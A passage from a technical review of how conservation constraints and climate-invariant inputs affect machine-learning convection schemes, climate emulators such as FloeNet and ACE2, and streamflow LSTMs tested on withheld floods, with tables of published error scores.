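| Unconstrained | 156 | 633 | 458 | 300,000 |
| Soft constraint, α = 0.01 | 154 | 471 | 125 | 2,000 |
| Soft constraint, α = 0.5 | 177 | 496 | 5 | 470 |
| Hard constraint | 169 | 567 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 28 | 265 |

In the warmer climate, the constrained networks had 10% to 26% less squared error than the unconstrained one. Beucler and colleagues concluded that constraints help a network generalize to conditions such as global warming. But every network's error was about three or four times as large as in its training climate.

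Some of that rise would occur without extrapolation, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which makes the heating and moistening from storms more variable and harder to predict. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler and colleagues trained separate networks on two versions of the ocean planet, one 8 K warmer than the other. When each network was tested in the climate it was trained on, the cold-climate network had an error of 172 and the warm-climate network had an error of 362.

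The constrained networks' advantage is only weak evidence that conservation itself helped. The network with the hard constraint closed every budget at +4 K, yet it had a larger error than either of the networks with soft constraints, which didn't close every budget. The penalty used in the soft constraints may have helped in another way, such as by discouraging the network from fitting noise, but the experiment doesn't test this. There was also only one network of each kind, and details of training can matter as much as the constraint. When Beucler and colleagues tuned their networks more carefully for their 2021 paper, the errors in the training climate were almost equal: 149 without a constraint, 151 with a soft one and 152 with a hard one. The tuned unconstrained network also had a violation of only 90, compared with 458 in 2019.

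### Why the penalty failed in the warmer climate

The soft constraint with α = 0.5 kept the typical violation to about 2 W/m² in the training climate, but at +4 K it was about 22 W/m². For comparison, Beucler and colleagues put the extra heating from carbon dioxide in realistic climate simulations at around 1 W/m². The violations are for single columns, so some may cancel over the whole planet, but a modeller can't assume they will. The violation at +4 K was still far smaller than the unconstrained network's, which was typically about 550 W/m². Violations can be much larger than the errors in individual outputs because each budget adds up the errors from many layers of air.

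Training with a penalty makes the errors in a budget nearly cancel only for the training inputs. Outside the training range, each output follows its own fitted slope, and the errors keep cancelling only if the slopes match closely.

The linear regression had a smaller violation at +4 K than the network with α = 0.5, although it was trained without a penalty. This is because an exact least-squares fit obeys, for every input, any linear law that all its training data obey. Beucler and colleagues trained the regression in small steps, like a network, which probably explains why some violation remained. The regression was the least accurate of the five models in both climates, so a small violation did not indicate a good prediction.

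### Global averages and the tropics

Raising the sea-surface temperature by 4 K everywhere takes only part of the planet outside the training range. The warmer planet's middle latitudes resemble places nearer the equator on the original planet, which the training data include. In the tropics, however, the surface is warmer than anywhere in the training data.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection*, looked at the tropics separately and found that the unconstrained, soft-constrained and hard-constrained networks all failed there, with errors as large as a fivefold overestimate of the moistening by storms. In 2021, Beucler and colleagues wrote that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good generalization far outside the training data, citing the tropics of a warmer climate as an example. They contrasted this with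 idealized flows with few independent quantities, where other researchers had found that constraints improved generalization.

The 2019 averages are compatible with the tropical failure. If a fifth of the planet is outside the training range and the error elsewhere is the same as in the training climate, the error in that fifth would have to be about 2,540 for the unconstrained network and 1,740 for the network with α = 0.01 to produce the global averages in the table. These are 16 and 11 times their errors in the training climate. The constrained network is clearly better, but its tropical predictions are still very poor.

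A network can overestimate moistening and still conserve water, because storms move water between layers. Suppose a storm moves 2 kg of water per square metre from the lower air to the upper air. If the network predicts that 10 kg moves, the upper air gains five times as much water as it should, but the column's total is still correct.

In the 2021 tests, hard constraints improved only some predictions, even in the training climate. The hard-constrained network predicted the sum of heating and moistening over all layers, which is part of the energy budget, more accurately than the other networks did. It did not predict the sum's individual components or precipitation more accurately.

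### Inputs that change less with the climate

Closing the budgets did not solve the problem, so Beucler and colleagues changed the input variables, starting with humidity. At 80% relative humidity, a kilogram of air near sea level contains about 18 g of water vapour at 27 °C and 22 g at 31 °C. A network that takes specific humidity as input may not have been trained on values as high as 22 g, but one that takes relative humidity receives 80% in both cases.

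In their second step, also in the 2020 paper, Beucler and colleagues rescaled the outputs. Convection carries energy from the surface to higher layers, and the surface supplies more of it in a warmer climate. They converted each layer's heating and moistening to watts per square metre and divided them by the average energy flux from surfaces at the same temperature. The network then predicts how the energy is shared among the layers, and multiplying by the flux gives the actual amounts. Both steps made the tropical predictions much better. The remaining errors arose partly because convection reaches higher in a warmer atmosphere.

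In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler and colleagues kept relative humidity and transformed two more inputs. To calculate the plume buoyancy that replaces temperature, they take air from near the surface and lift it without mixing in any surrounding air. Its total energy (heat, the latent heat of its vapour, and height) stays constant, which gives the plume's temperature at each level. The buoyancy is then

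B ≈ g × (T_plume − T) ÷ T

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins. A plume 3 K warmer than air at 270 K has a buoyancy of about 0.11 m/s², whether the planet as a whole is warm or cool.

The other input was the latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries up from the surface. It was divided by the amount of vapour that the air near the surface could still take up, which leaves a quantity that depends mostly on wind speed and air density. These change less with warming. The method works less well over land, where evaporation does not follow the same rule.

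Choosing these variables took physical knowledge and some trial and error. A simpler option was to subtract the temperature at each level from the temperature near the surface, but temperatures near the top of the troposphere hardly change as the surface warms, so the differences still shift. Transforming temperature alone seemed to make generalization worse. It helped only after humidity, which changes most between climates, had been transformed.

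They then trained models on a planet 4 K cooler than the reference and tested them on one 4 K warmer, a gap of 8 K. The errors are again in W² m⁻⁴.

| Model | Error in the cold climate | Error 8 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, ordinary inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, transformed inputs | 295 | 671 |
| Network, ordinary inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 |
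| Network trained in the warm climate, ordinary inputs | – | 362 |

With ordinary inputs, the network did much worse than linear regression in the warm climate. Transforming the inputs removed 81% of its error, leaving the error only 17% higher than that of a network trained on the warm planet. Most of the improvement came from using relative humidity as an input, which cut the error in the tropics by a factor of five to ten. On a simulated planet with continents, the three transformations together reduced the error at 8 K of warming from 709 to 292.

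Transformed inputs helped less when the geography changed. A network trained on the cold ocean planet had an error of 1,098 on the cold planet with continents. Transformed inputs reduced this to 297, but linear regression had an error of 242. The network beat linear regression, with an error of 224, only after the addition of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each training step, and a layer that standardizes the inputs. In the test across 8 K of warming, the same additions raised the error of the network with transformed inputs from 422 to 483.

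An analysis of the trained networks suggests why the new inputs help. With ordinary inputs, the heating predicted at a given height depended on temperature and humidity throughout much of the air column, and some of these links looked like accidental correlations. With the new inputs, it depended mainly on conditions near that height, because the buoyancy calculation already accounts for the influence of air near the surface.

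Transforming the outputs added little. Beucler and colleagues assumed they knew the distribution of heating and moistening in the warmer climate and adjusted the predictions to match it. The share of variation that the network explained rose only from 58% to 62%, so they left the outputs unchanged in their main method.

The transformed inputs do not enforce conservation, but a modeller can combine them with a hard constraint. Beucler and colleagues built a network that takes relative humidity as an input and added fixed layers that convert it to specific humidity, so the hard constraint can still close the budgets.

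### A network that learns its own inputs

*CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) trains a network to find suitable variables itself. The network converts the temperature and humidity at each level into three numbers and uses two of them for prediction. Training penalizes differences between the distributions of these two numbers in the present and warmer climates. It also requires the network to reconstruct the original inputs from all three numbers, so that they keep the relevant information. The method uses temperature and humidity from the warmer climate, but not the resulting cloud processes.

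They compared this with ordinary inputs and with relative humidity and buoyancy, using simulations that Beucler and colleagues had also used. O'Gorman took part in both studies. The score is R², which has the same scale as NSE.

| Inputs | R², training climate | R², +4 K |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and humidity | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned | 0.75 | 0.53 |

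Using relative humidity and buoyancy as inputs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy here. These scores cover five separate processes, including precipitation formation and the fall of cloud ice. When Liu and O'Gorman predicted only the total changes in energy and water, as Beucler and colleagues had done, the learned inputs and the physical ones performed about equally well at +4 K.

Precipitation is harder to predict. In the warmer tropics, the network with ordinary inputs predicted far too much extreme rain, while the one with relative humidity and buoyancy predicted too little rain, both on average and in extremes. The network with learned inputs reproduced the increase in the heaviest rain well but predicted too few events between 40 and 300 mm a day. Its accuracy at +4 K also varied more between training runs than that of the network with physical inputs.

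### Inside a running climate model

In all the tests so far, the simulation gives the network correct inputs at every step. In a running climate model, the network's outputs change the atmosphere and therefore its next inputs. A small error can push the model towards conditions absent from the network's training data, and some runs crash.

In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) trained 330 networks for each of four sets of inputs and ran them on the ocean planet at +4 K. Only 4.5% of the runs with specific humidity completed a year, compared with 13% of those with relative humidity. Adding north–south wind, ozone and the sun's angle to relative humidity raised this to 23%. The researchers chose many of the networks' features at random, so some would probably have crashed in the training climate too.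 The differences between input sets are therefore more informative than the low completion rates.

None of these networks enforced conservation, which Lin and colleagues say would have required extra inputs and outputs. They conclude that better inputs help but do not remove the need to train on several climates. *Navigating the Noise* (2023), which reports thousands of runs in a climate model, also found that using relative humidity as an input made runs more stable and that training on several climates improved stability and accuracy.

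Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation*, had more success with a more limited task. Their network replaced only the deep-convection formulas in a global model with realistic geography, and learned from those formulas rather than from a detailed cloud model. A second network first determined whether a column had any deep convection. All their runs remained stable for five years, even at +4 K.

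With specific humidity as an input, the typical error in the map of average precipitation was 0.65 mm a day in the present climate and 0.98 mm at +4 K. Using relative humidity instead reduced the error at +4 K to 0.85 mm, removing about 40% of the increase. It also made the simulated heat radiated to space more accurate but the sunlight budget less accurate, possibly because the model produced too much liquid cloud.

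A network that Germain and colleagues trained at +4 K worked well in both climates. Cooling is easier than warming for such a network because the middle latitudes of a warmer planet resemble parts of today's tropics. In the 8 K experiment, the network trained on the warm planet with ordinary inputs also did better, with an error of 386 on the cold planet compared with 2,167 in the opposite direction. Training on a warmer climate is therefore effective when a good simulation of it exists, but Liu and O'Gorman point out that the network's accuracy then depends on that simulation being right, which is difficult to check against observations.

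Another approach is to use the network only where it is likely to be accurate. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a network on data from one climate model and ran it in another. The network also predicts its own error, and when the predicted error is large, the climate model gives more weight to a conventional convection formula. They trained the network with a soft conservation penalty and random noise in the inputs. The simulations stayed stable for 20 years under historical sea temperatures. Heuer and colleagues credit the penalty with better conservation, the switch to the conventional formula with better accuracy, and the noise with stability. But the predicted error is also a fitted output, so it too can be wrong for unfamiliar inputs. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate method for detecting such inputs might be more reliable.

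## Sea-ice and atmosphere emulators run for decades in other climates

An emulator of the atmosphere or sea ice starts from one correct state, predicts the state six hours later, and uses each prediction as the input for the next. Its errors therefore carry over from step to step, unlike those of the convection networks in one-step tests, and a 140-year run takes about 204,000 steps.

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that the training loss measures forecasts at most a few days ahead, and that a lower loss does not guarantee a better simulated climate after decades. Many emulators built for weather forecasting drift or become unstable after several months. According to *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026), some drift warmer or colder than their reference climate even in 10-day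 forecasts.

### When a small leak matters

Conservation can help a long run by stopping small leaks from adding up, but how far a leak adds up depends on the quantity. If a model creates an amount ε each day, and natural processes remove a fraction 1/τ of any excess each day, the excess stops growing when it reaches

excess = ε × τ

For water vapour, τ is roughly ten days, because moister air produces more rain and takes up less evaporation. A model that creates 0.003 mm of water a day, about a thousandth of the world's average precipitation, would end up with only 0.03 mm too much in an atmosphere that holds about 25 mm. Dry air (all the gases except water vapour) has no comparable source or sink, so errors accumulate. An error of 0.001 hPa in average surface pressure at each six-hour step would grow to about 1.5 hPa in a year and 146 hPa in a century, when normal pressure is about 1,000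 hPa.

This calculation assumes that the network has learned the processes that remove an excess. If it hasn't, errors can grow until the run blows up, as *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) describes. The paper also warns that a stable run with realistic averages may still respond wrongly when conditions change, because the new conditions are outside the emulator's training data.

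### Sea ice in a colder and a warmer climate

Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues (2026), in *FloeNet*, built an emulator of a sea-ice model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL). For each grid cell, the network predicts how fast ice grows (G), how fast it melts (M, a negative number) and the net rate at which it drifts in from neighbouring cells (T). The new ice mass is then

m(t + Δt) = m(t) + (G + M + T) × Δt

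where Δt is six hours. The network also predicts the mass directly, but FloeNet overwrites that prediction with this sum. If the sum is below zero, FloeNet adjusts the three terms until the cell holds exactly no ice. It treats snow and the area covered by ice in a similar way.

This hard constraint makes the mass in each cell agree with the predicted gains and losses, but it does not require the ice that drifts out of one cell to arrive in another, or the ice growth to match the heat that the ice loses.

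Gregory and colleagues trained FloeNet on the years 1969–2005 of a simulation driven by historical weather, then ran it with weather and ocean conditions from CM4, a GFDL climate model. One run covered 140 years of pre-industrial climate, and the other covered 140 years in which CO₂ rises by 1% a year, quadrupling by the end. FloeNet receives winds, snowfall, sunlight and heat fluxes that already reflect the warming, but not CO₂ itself. The test therefore concerns how the ice responds to those conditions, not how much CO₂ warms the planet.

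For comparison, they trained a "full-state" network with the same architecture and driving data. It predicts the new ice mass, area and velocity directly, with no budget. The table shows the bias in each network's average Arctic ice volume.

| Climate | FloeNet (km³) | Full-state network (km³) |
|---|---|---|
| Present day, 2006–2022 | +40 | +1,175 |
| Pre-industrial | +2,645 | +3,470 |
| CO₂ rising by 1% a year | +1,389 | +2,616 |

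FloeNet's advantage shrank outside the training climate. Its bias was 97% smaller than the full-state network's in the present climate, 24% smaller in the pre-industrial climate and 47% smaller under rising CO₂. Both networks also lost ice too quickly as CO₂ rose. Gregory and colleagues give trends of −1,258 km³ a year for FloeNet, −1,335 for the full-state network and −1,039 for CM4, so the networks' declines were 21% and 28% too steep. The unit should probably be km³ a decade, which would not change the percentages. Losing 1,039 km³ every year for 140 years would take several times as much ice as the Arctic holds.

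Total volume understates the difference between the networks. In the pre-industrial run, the full-state network made the ice too thick north of Greenland and too thin towards the Pacific, and these errors partly cancelled in the total. FloeNet's errors had a more consistent pattern. It also reproduced year-to-year changes in volume better, with correlations above 0.96 in the Antarctic and 0.76 in the Arctic in all three climates.

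The full-state network stayed stable for all 140 years of rising CO₂, including summers with almost no ice, so stability on this task did not require conservation. One likely reason is that the driving conditions come from the simulation and keep pulling both networks back toward it. Once nearly all the ice melts each summer, the melt also removes most of the error in ice mass.

The two networks differ in what they predict as well as in whether they conserve mass, and no experiment in the paper or its supplement separates these effects. Separating them would take a network that predicts growth, melt and drift but still predicts the mass separately. Other design choices matter a great deal, even among networks that predict the same budget terms as FloeNet. In the supplement, Gregory and colleagues report that using a different architecture raised the typical error in Arctic ice thickness by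 9.5 cm, nearly doubling it, and that lengthening FloeNet's time step from six hours to five days raised it by 18.6 cm.

FloeNet made Arctic ice too thick in both the colder and the warmer climate. If it had simply reproduced its training climate, the ice would have been too thin in the colder climate and too thick in the warmer one. Gregory and colleagues instead suspect that FloeNet may grow more ice than the heat loss allows, because it does not conserve energy. They plan to add an energy budget, which would test this explanation.

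### How ACE2 conserves air and water

ACE2, an atmosphere emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, takes sea-surface temperature and sea ice as given and predicts temperature, wind and water in eight layers of air. Its developers added hard constraints on dry air and moisture when they began to run it for a century at a time. Surface pressure reflects the weight of the air above, so ACE2 can keep the global mass of dry air constant by correcting the pressure.

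To close the global moisture budget, ACE2 multiplies the predicted precipitation everywhere by the same factor:

r = (E − ΔW) ÷ P

Here E is global evaporation during the step, ΔW is the change in atmospheric water, and P is the network's predicted global precipitation. If evaporation is 3.00 mm a day, atmospheric water rises by 0.02 mm a day and the network predicts 2.80 mm of precipitation a day, the factor is 2.98 ÷ 2.80, or about 1.06. Because the corrected precipitation is calculated from the other two terms, it includes any errors in them.

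In *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026) continued training another atmosphere emulator, CAMulator, and calculated the loss after a correction of this kind. If the network halves its precipitation everywhere, r doubles and the corrected precipitation stays the same, so the loss does not penalize the error in the raw amount. Over 18 passes through the training data, raw global precipitation went from 4% too low to 20% too low, and the required correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. The budget still closed to rounding error throughout, and the corrected global total became slightly more accurate.

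Chapman and colleagues then calculated the loss before the correction and added a penalty on (r − 1)², while still correcting the final output. The required correction fell below 1% within one more pass. In shorter training runs, either change alone prevented the fault. They did not show that the fault makes the corrected output worse, but a single global factor can't fix errors in where the rain falls. ACE2 uses the same correction and also calculates its loss after applying it. Its published results omit the size of the correction, so ACE2 could have the same fault.

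With its constraints, ACE2 ran stably for 1,000 years when the same sea-surface temperatures repeated every year. Clark and colleagues' newer version, ACE2S-SHiELD+, also conserves energy and interacts with a simple ocean. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) ran it for 1,000 years in each of four climates, and three of the runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth run, stratospheric water fell to almost nothing, and the global average air temperature then rose by 1.6 K in about eight years. Energy conservation does not prevent such a shift, because the network also predicts the energy that enters and leaves the atmosphere. If those predictions are wrong, the energy budget can balance in the wrong climate.

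### Atmosphere models given warmer oceans

The AI Model Intercomparison Project, or AIMIP, compares how different models respond to the same change. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight models from six groups. The groups trained them on data from roughly 1979 to 2014 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The models then simulated 1979–2024 from observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, without CO₂ as an input. Most matched ERA5's average climate better than the atmosphere component of CM4 did, though CM4 had not been fitted to ERA5.

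The groups also repeated the simulation with the sea surface 2 K and 4 K warmer everywhere. No observations exist for such a world, but physics-based models give a plausible pattern in which air over the ocean warms about as much as the water and land warms more. The table shows seven of the groups' models and leaves out a coarser version of NeuralGCM, a hybrid that calculates large-scale air motion from physical equations and uses a network for the remaining processes.

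| Model | Conservation | Response to warmer oceans |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Precipitation calculated from the water budget | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | None reported | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | None reported | Warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1 | Hard constraints on dry air and moisture | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |
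| cBottle and MD-1.5 | None reported | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |

Having conservation constraints did not predict how a model responded. ACE2.1 has hard constraints but cooled the land, like two models with no reported constraint. DLESyM has no constraints and came close to CM4. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether adding a constraint to one of them would help. ACE2.1's constraints did not prevent the mistake because an atmosphere can cool over land without gaining or losing dry air or water.

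Some of the differences may come from how the models represent sea-surface temperature over land, where it has no value. DLESyM fills the gap by interpolating between oceans, and its developers warmed those filled values too, so the network received warmer input over land. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 use fixed values there, which were not warmed. Henn and colleagues point out that this does not fully explain the results. ArchesWeather warmed over land and cBottle cooled, although both use fixed values, and ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM responded very differently, although both combine ocean and land temperatures in one field.

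*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement among five of the AIMIP models. With oceans 2 K warmer, the variance between their land temperatures rose from 0.73 to 1.42 K², so the typical spread grew from 0.85 K to 1.2 K. Five physics-based models had a larger variance, 2.18 K², even under historical conditions. The AIMIP models all learned from the same record, so their close agreement within that record is weak evidence that they will agree, or be right, in other climates.

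NeuralGCM's physical equations did not make it better than ACE2 in every test. In *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2*, Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) ran earlier versions of ACE2 and NeuralGCM 37 times each and compared their regional trends for 1981–2014 with ERA5. ACE2 reproduced the warming at different heights in the northern middle latitudes better than NeuralGCM. That version of NeuralGCM also needed a fixed global average surface pressure to stay stable, even though its equations describe how air moves.

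The ACE2 version that Rucker and colleagues tested received CO₂ as an input. ACE2.1, which did not, underestimated even the historical warming trend. This suggests that the earlier version relied on CO₂ to produce that trend.

### Confusing CO₂ with sea-surface temperature

CO₂ and sea-surface temperature have risen together, so a network trained on the historical record can attribute warming to either, much as a streamflow network can confuse the effects of temperature and sunlight. CO₂ also rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it, which is why AIMIP excluded it.

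When the sea-surface temperature is given, it largely determines how warm the air near the surface is. Adding CO₂ has its clearest direct effect in the stratosphere, which it cools. Clark and colleagues tested whether ACE models had learned to separate these effects by changing one input without the other and comparing the results with SHiELD, the physics-based model that these emulators imitate. With observed sea-surface temperatures but CO₂ held at its 1979 level, an ACE2 version trained on historical simulations warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, much less than SHiELD. With the oceans 4 K warmer and CO₂ unchanged, it simulated cooler land.

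Another version, ACE2-SOM, has a simple ocean that can warm. It was trained on climates that had already adjusted to one, two or four times the present CO₂, and it accurately simulated a climate with three times the present level. But it had not learned how long the atmosphere takes to change from one CO₂ level's climate to another's. When Clark and colleagues abruptly quadrupled CO₂, ACE2-SOM's lower atmosphere reached the temperature of a fully adjusted climate within about 90 days, and its stratosphere did so in less than 15. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warms gradually with the ocean.

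The moisture constraint conserved water exactly, but it carried this error into precipitation and made the precipitation response worse. The atmosphere gained almost 10 mm of water in 90 days, far more than the predicted evaporation could supply at first. To close the budget, the correction cut global precipitation by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times the drop in SHiELD.

Clark and colleagues fixed the problem with new training data. They ran nine five-year SHiELD simulations in which the sea surface warms by 1 K a year while CO₂ jumps to a new random level every 30 days. The level is

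CO₂ = 2ⁿ × X₀

where n is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times a recent concentration. CO₂ therefore ranges from a quarter of that concentration to 16 times it, with no link to the ocean's temperature.

They also tested an energy constraint. After each step, it changes the temperature of the whole atmosphere by the same amount, so that the gain in stored energy matches the net energy coming in. Correcting an imbalance of 1 W/m² over six hours takes a change of only about 0.002 K. They trained models with and without the new data and with and without this constraint, twice for each combination and always on 90 years of simulation. All the models already conserved dry air and moisture.

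The new data made a far larger difference than the energy constraint. With both, the model reproduced SHiELD's air-temperature response to a 4 K warmer ocean with a typical error of 0.22 K. Removing the constraint did not consistently change that error. After the sudden quadrupling of CO₂, the constraint slowed the response of models trained without the new data, but they still adjusted too quickly. Models trained with the new data followed SHiELD closely, and they approximately conserved energy even without the constraint. Unlike the FloeNet comparison, this experiment separates the effect of a constraint from that of the training data. A more detailed energy constraint might still help more, because this one corrects only the global total.

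Changing the architecture can also correct part of an emulator's response to added CO₂. In *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) used an earlier ACE model trained on data with a constant CO₂ level. They calculated the extra heating from CO₂ with a physics-based radiation code and added it to the emulator's temperatures at every step. The heating was small, about 0.1 K a day, but nearly uniform around the globe, which never happens in ordinary weather. The standard network, which combines information from the whole globe, predicted the wrong change in precipitation. A version trained on the same data that calculated precipitation and evaporation from nearby air reproduced the change in a physics-based model. These runs lasted a month and kept the ocean temperature fixed, so they do not cover the slower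 response as the ocean warms.

Researchers can vary CO₂ and ocean temperature separately in a simulation, but ERA5 contains only the combinations that occurred. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to make better use of the historical record by hiding up to 20 randomly chosen inputs at a time during training, which discourages a network from relying on any single one. They followed the AIMIP rule against using CO₂ as an input, so their model had to get the warming trend from the ocean.

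They combined this masking with a change of variables, subtracting the global average surface temperature from every temperature field, giving it to the network as a separate input, and adding it back to the output. In a warm year, the remaining differences are closer to those in the training data than the original temperatures are. The table shows errors in global average near-surface air temperature for 2015–2024, after training on 1979–2008. The fine grid has a spacing of 1° and the coarse grid 4°.

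| Method | Error, fine grid (K) | Trend error, fine grid (K per decade) | Error, coarse grid (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.51 |
| Masking only | 0.51 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| Average subtracted only | 0.40 | −0.28 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.17 |

Combining the two changes worked best on both grids, although the model still underestimated the warming. The effect of each change alone is less clear. On the fine grid, either one alone increased the error, but each result comes from a single training run. On the coarse grid, where the figures are averages of five runs, most of the improvement came from subtracting the average. Yermakov and colleagues did not test oceans 2 K or 4 K warmer, and because the model does not take CO₂ as an input, the results cannot show whether masking would separate the effect of CO₂ from that of the ocean.

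All four fine-grid models became too dry after 2015. Adding masking to the version with the average subtracted increased the error in the atmosphere's total water from 0.54 to 0.73 kg/m². The models conserve moisture at every step, but conservation does not determine how much water the air should hold.

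## Floods and extremes withheld from training

Hydrologists train streamflow networks on measurements from real rivers instead of simulations, so they have to find unfamiliar conditions within those measurements. One way is to train the model without the years that had the largest floods, then test it on those years.

Hydrologists rank floods by return period. A five-year flood is the flow that a river has a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding in any year. Hydrologists estimate its size by fitting a probability distribution to the largest flow of each year on record. In the tests described here, the training data contain only years in which the river stayed at or below its five-year flood. The LSTM uses 365 days of weather for each prediction, so the modellers also leave a one-year gap between training and test data.

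Predictions of a withheld flood can be checked against measured flow, unlike predictions for a simulated warmer climate. But the flood happened in today's climate, and when 100 mm of rain falls in a day, the few millimetres that evaporate have little effect on the flow. Predicting such floods well is therefore weak evidence that a model will divide water correctly between runoff and evapotranspiration as the air warms.

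The withheld floods may also be more similar to the training data than they seem. Modellers select the withheld years by flow, not rainfall, and a large flood can follow moderate rain on wet ground or melting snow, so the rainfall may be within the training range. The networks are also usually trained on hundreds of rivers. A flow of 40 mm a day might be a 50-year flood on a river in dry country but an ordinary one in a wetter region, so the training data may include many flows of that size. A process-based model calibrated on the dry river alone has no such examples.

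### The 2022 test and its correction

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, compared four models on 498 catchments in the United States. They trained an LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM) on all the catchments together. The third was the Sacramento model, a conventional model built from a few linked water stores, which they calibrated separately for each catchment. The fourth was the US National Water Model, a process-based model that the government had already calibrated.

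The table shows Frame and colleagues' median scores for two tests on the years 1996–2014. In the ordinary test, the first three models had trained on every year from 1981 to 1995, including those with large floods. In the other test, the training data excluded years with floods above the five-year level, and the scores cover only years with such floods.

| Model | NSE, ordinary test | NSE, withheld floods | Bias in highest 2% of flows, ordinary test | Bias in highest 2% of flows, withheld floods |
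|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| MC-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| Sacramento | 0.63 | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

NSE measures errors relative to the variation in flow, which is greater in flood years, so the higher NSE in those years does not mean that the models predicted floods better than ordinary flows. The bias shows that all four models underestimated high flows, and by more in the flood years.

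Frame and colleagues concluded that the LSTM and the MC-LSTM both stayed relatively accurate on floods larger than any in a river's training record, and that adding mass conservation reduced accuracy on extreme events. The second result surprised them. An LSTM can discard some of the rain from a record storm, whereas an MC-LSTM has to store or release all of it. However, the MC-LSTM can release water to its loss cell instead of the river.

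The evidence that conservation harms extrapolation is mixed even within this study. The MC-LSTM's NSE was clearly lower than the LSTM's only in the test on withheld floods. But its underestimate of high flows was about 6 percentage points worse than the LSTM's in the ordinary test and 7 points worse in the withheld-flood test, so most of that disadvantage existed without extrapolation. In a third test, on the years 1989–1999, the MC-LSTM underestimated high flows slightly less than the LSTM did (17% against 18%). Frame and colleagues describe this high-flow measure as volatile.

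Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) reported in *Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”* that their code had mistakenly started each year on 10 January instead of 1 October, so parts of some withheld years could have entered the training data. They also corrected their description of the training set, which contained at most 13 years per catchment rather than every year without a large flood.

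With the split corrected, the LSTM, the MC-LSTM and the Sacramento model all lost accuracy at a similar rate as floods became rarer. Both networks still beat the Sacramento model on every measure and for every size of flood. The National Water Model now had the smallest errors in peak flow for floods above the 25-year level, but its calibration had not excluded large floods, so the comparison is unfair. The corrigendum has new graphs but no new median scores, so the table's results for withheld floods come from the faulty split. The size of the gap between the two networks is therefore uncertain.

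Frame and colleagues argue that a constraint might not help because a large neural network can already represent a very wide range of functions, including ones that conserve water. A constraint removes some of these functions and adds none, so it is useful only if it helps training find a better one. This argument is good when training data are plentiful, but when they are scarce, many functions fit the data about equally well and behave differently away from those data. A constraint can then exclude some of those that predict poorly there.

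### Errors in the rainfall data

A model that must conserve water must also account for water that gauges record by mistake. Frame and colleagues measured this drawback with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, in their 2023 study of strict mass conservation. The datasets differ most clearly in the eastern half of the United States, where Daymet has more rain. With Daymet, the Sacramento model predicted too much runoff across that region, which suggests that Daymet overestimates the rainfall there.

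If conventional models did worse than LSTMs mainly because they have to balance a faulty budget, the MC-LSTM should do about as badly as the Sacramento model. Frame and colleagues tested this on 530 catchments in ordinary years, without withholding floods from training. Besides NSE, they calculated mutual information, which measures how much a model's predictions reduce uncertainty about the observed flow.

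| Score and rainfall data | LSTM | MC-LSTM | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSE, Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NSE, NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information, Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information, NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

With Daymet, the LSTM's median NSE was 0.12 higher than the Sacramento model's but only 0.01 higher than the MC-LSTM's. With NLDAS, the two networks scored the same. Frame and colleagues concluded that strict conservation reduces accuracy but explains only a small part of the gap between deep learning and conventional models. They attributed most of the gap to the conventional models' equations for how water moves.

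The result is less clear for mutual information, where the step from the LSTM to the MC-LSTM accounts for about two-fifths of the gap with either dataset. These shares are rough because the scores have only two decimal places. They are also upper limits on how much of the gap conservation explains, since the networks differ in other ways, such as the number of stores. On another accuracy score, however, the MC-LSTM beat the LSTM in 208 catchments with Daymet and in 282, more than half, with NLDAS.

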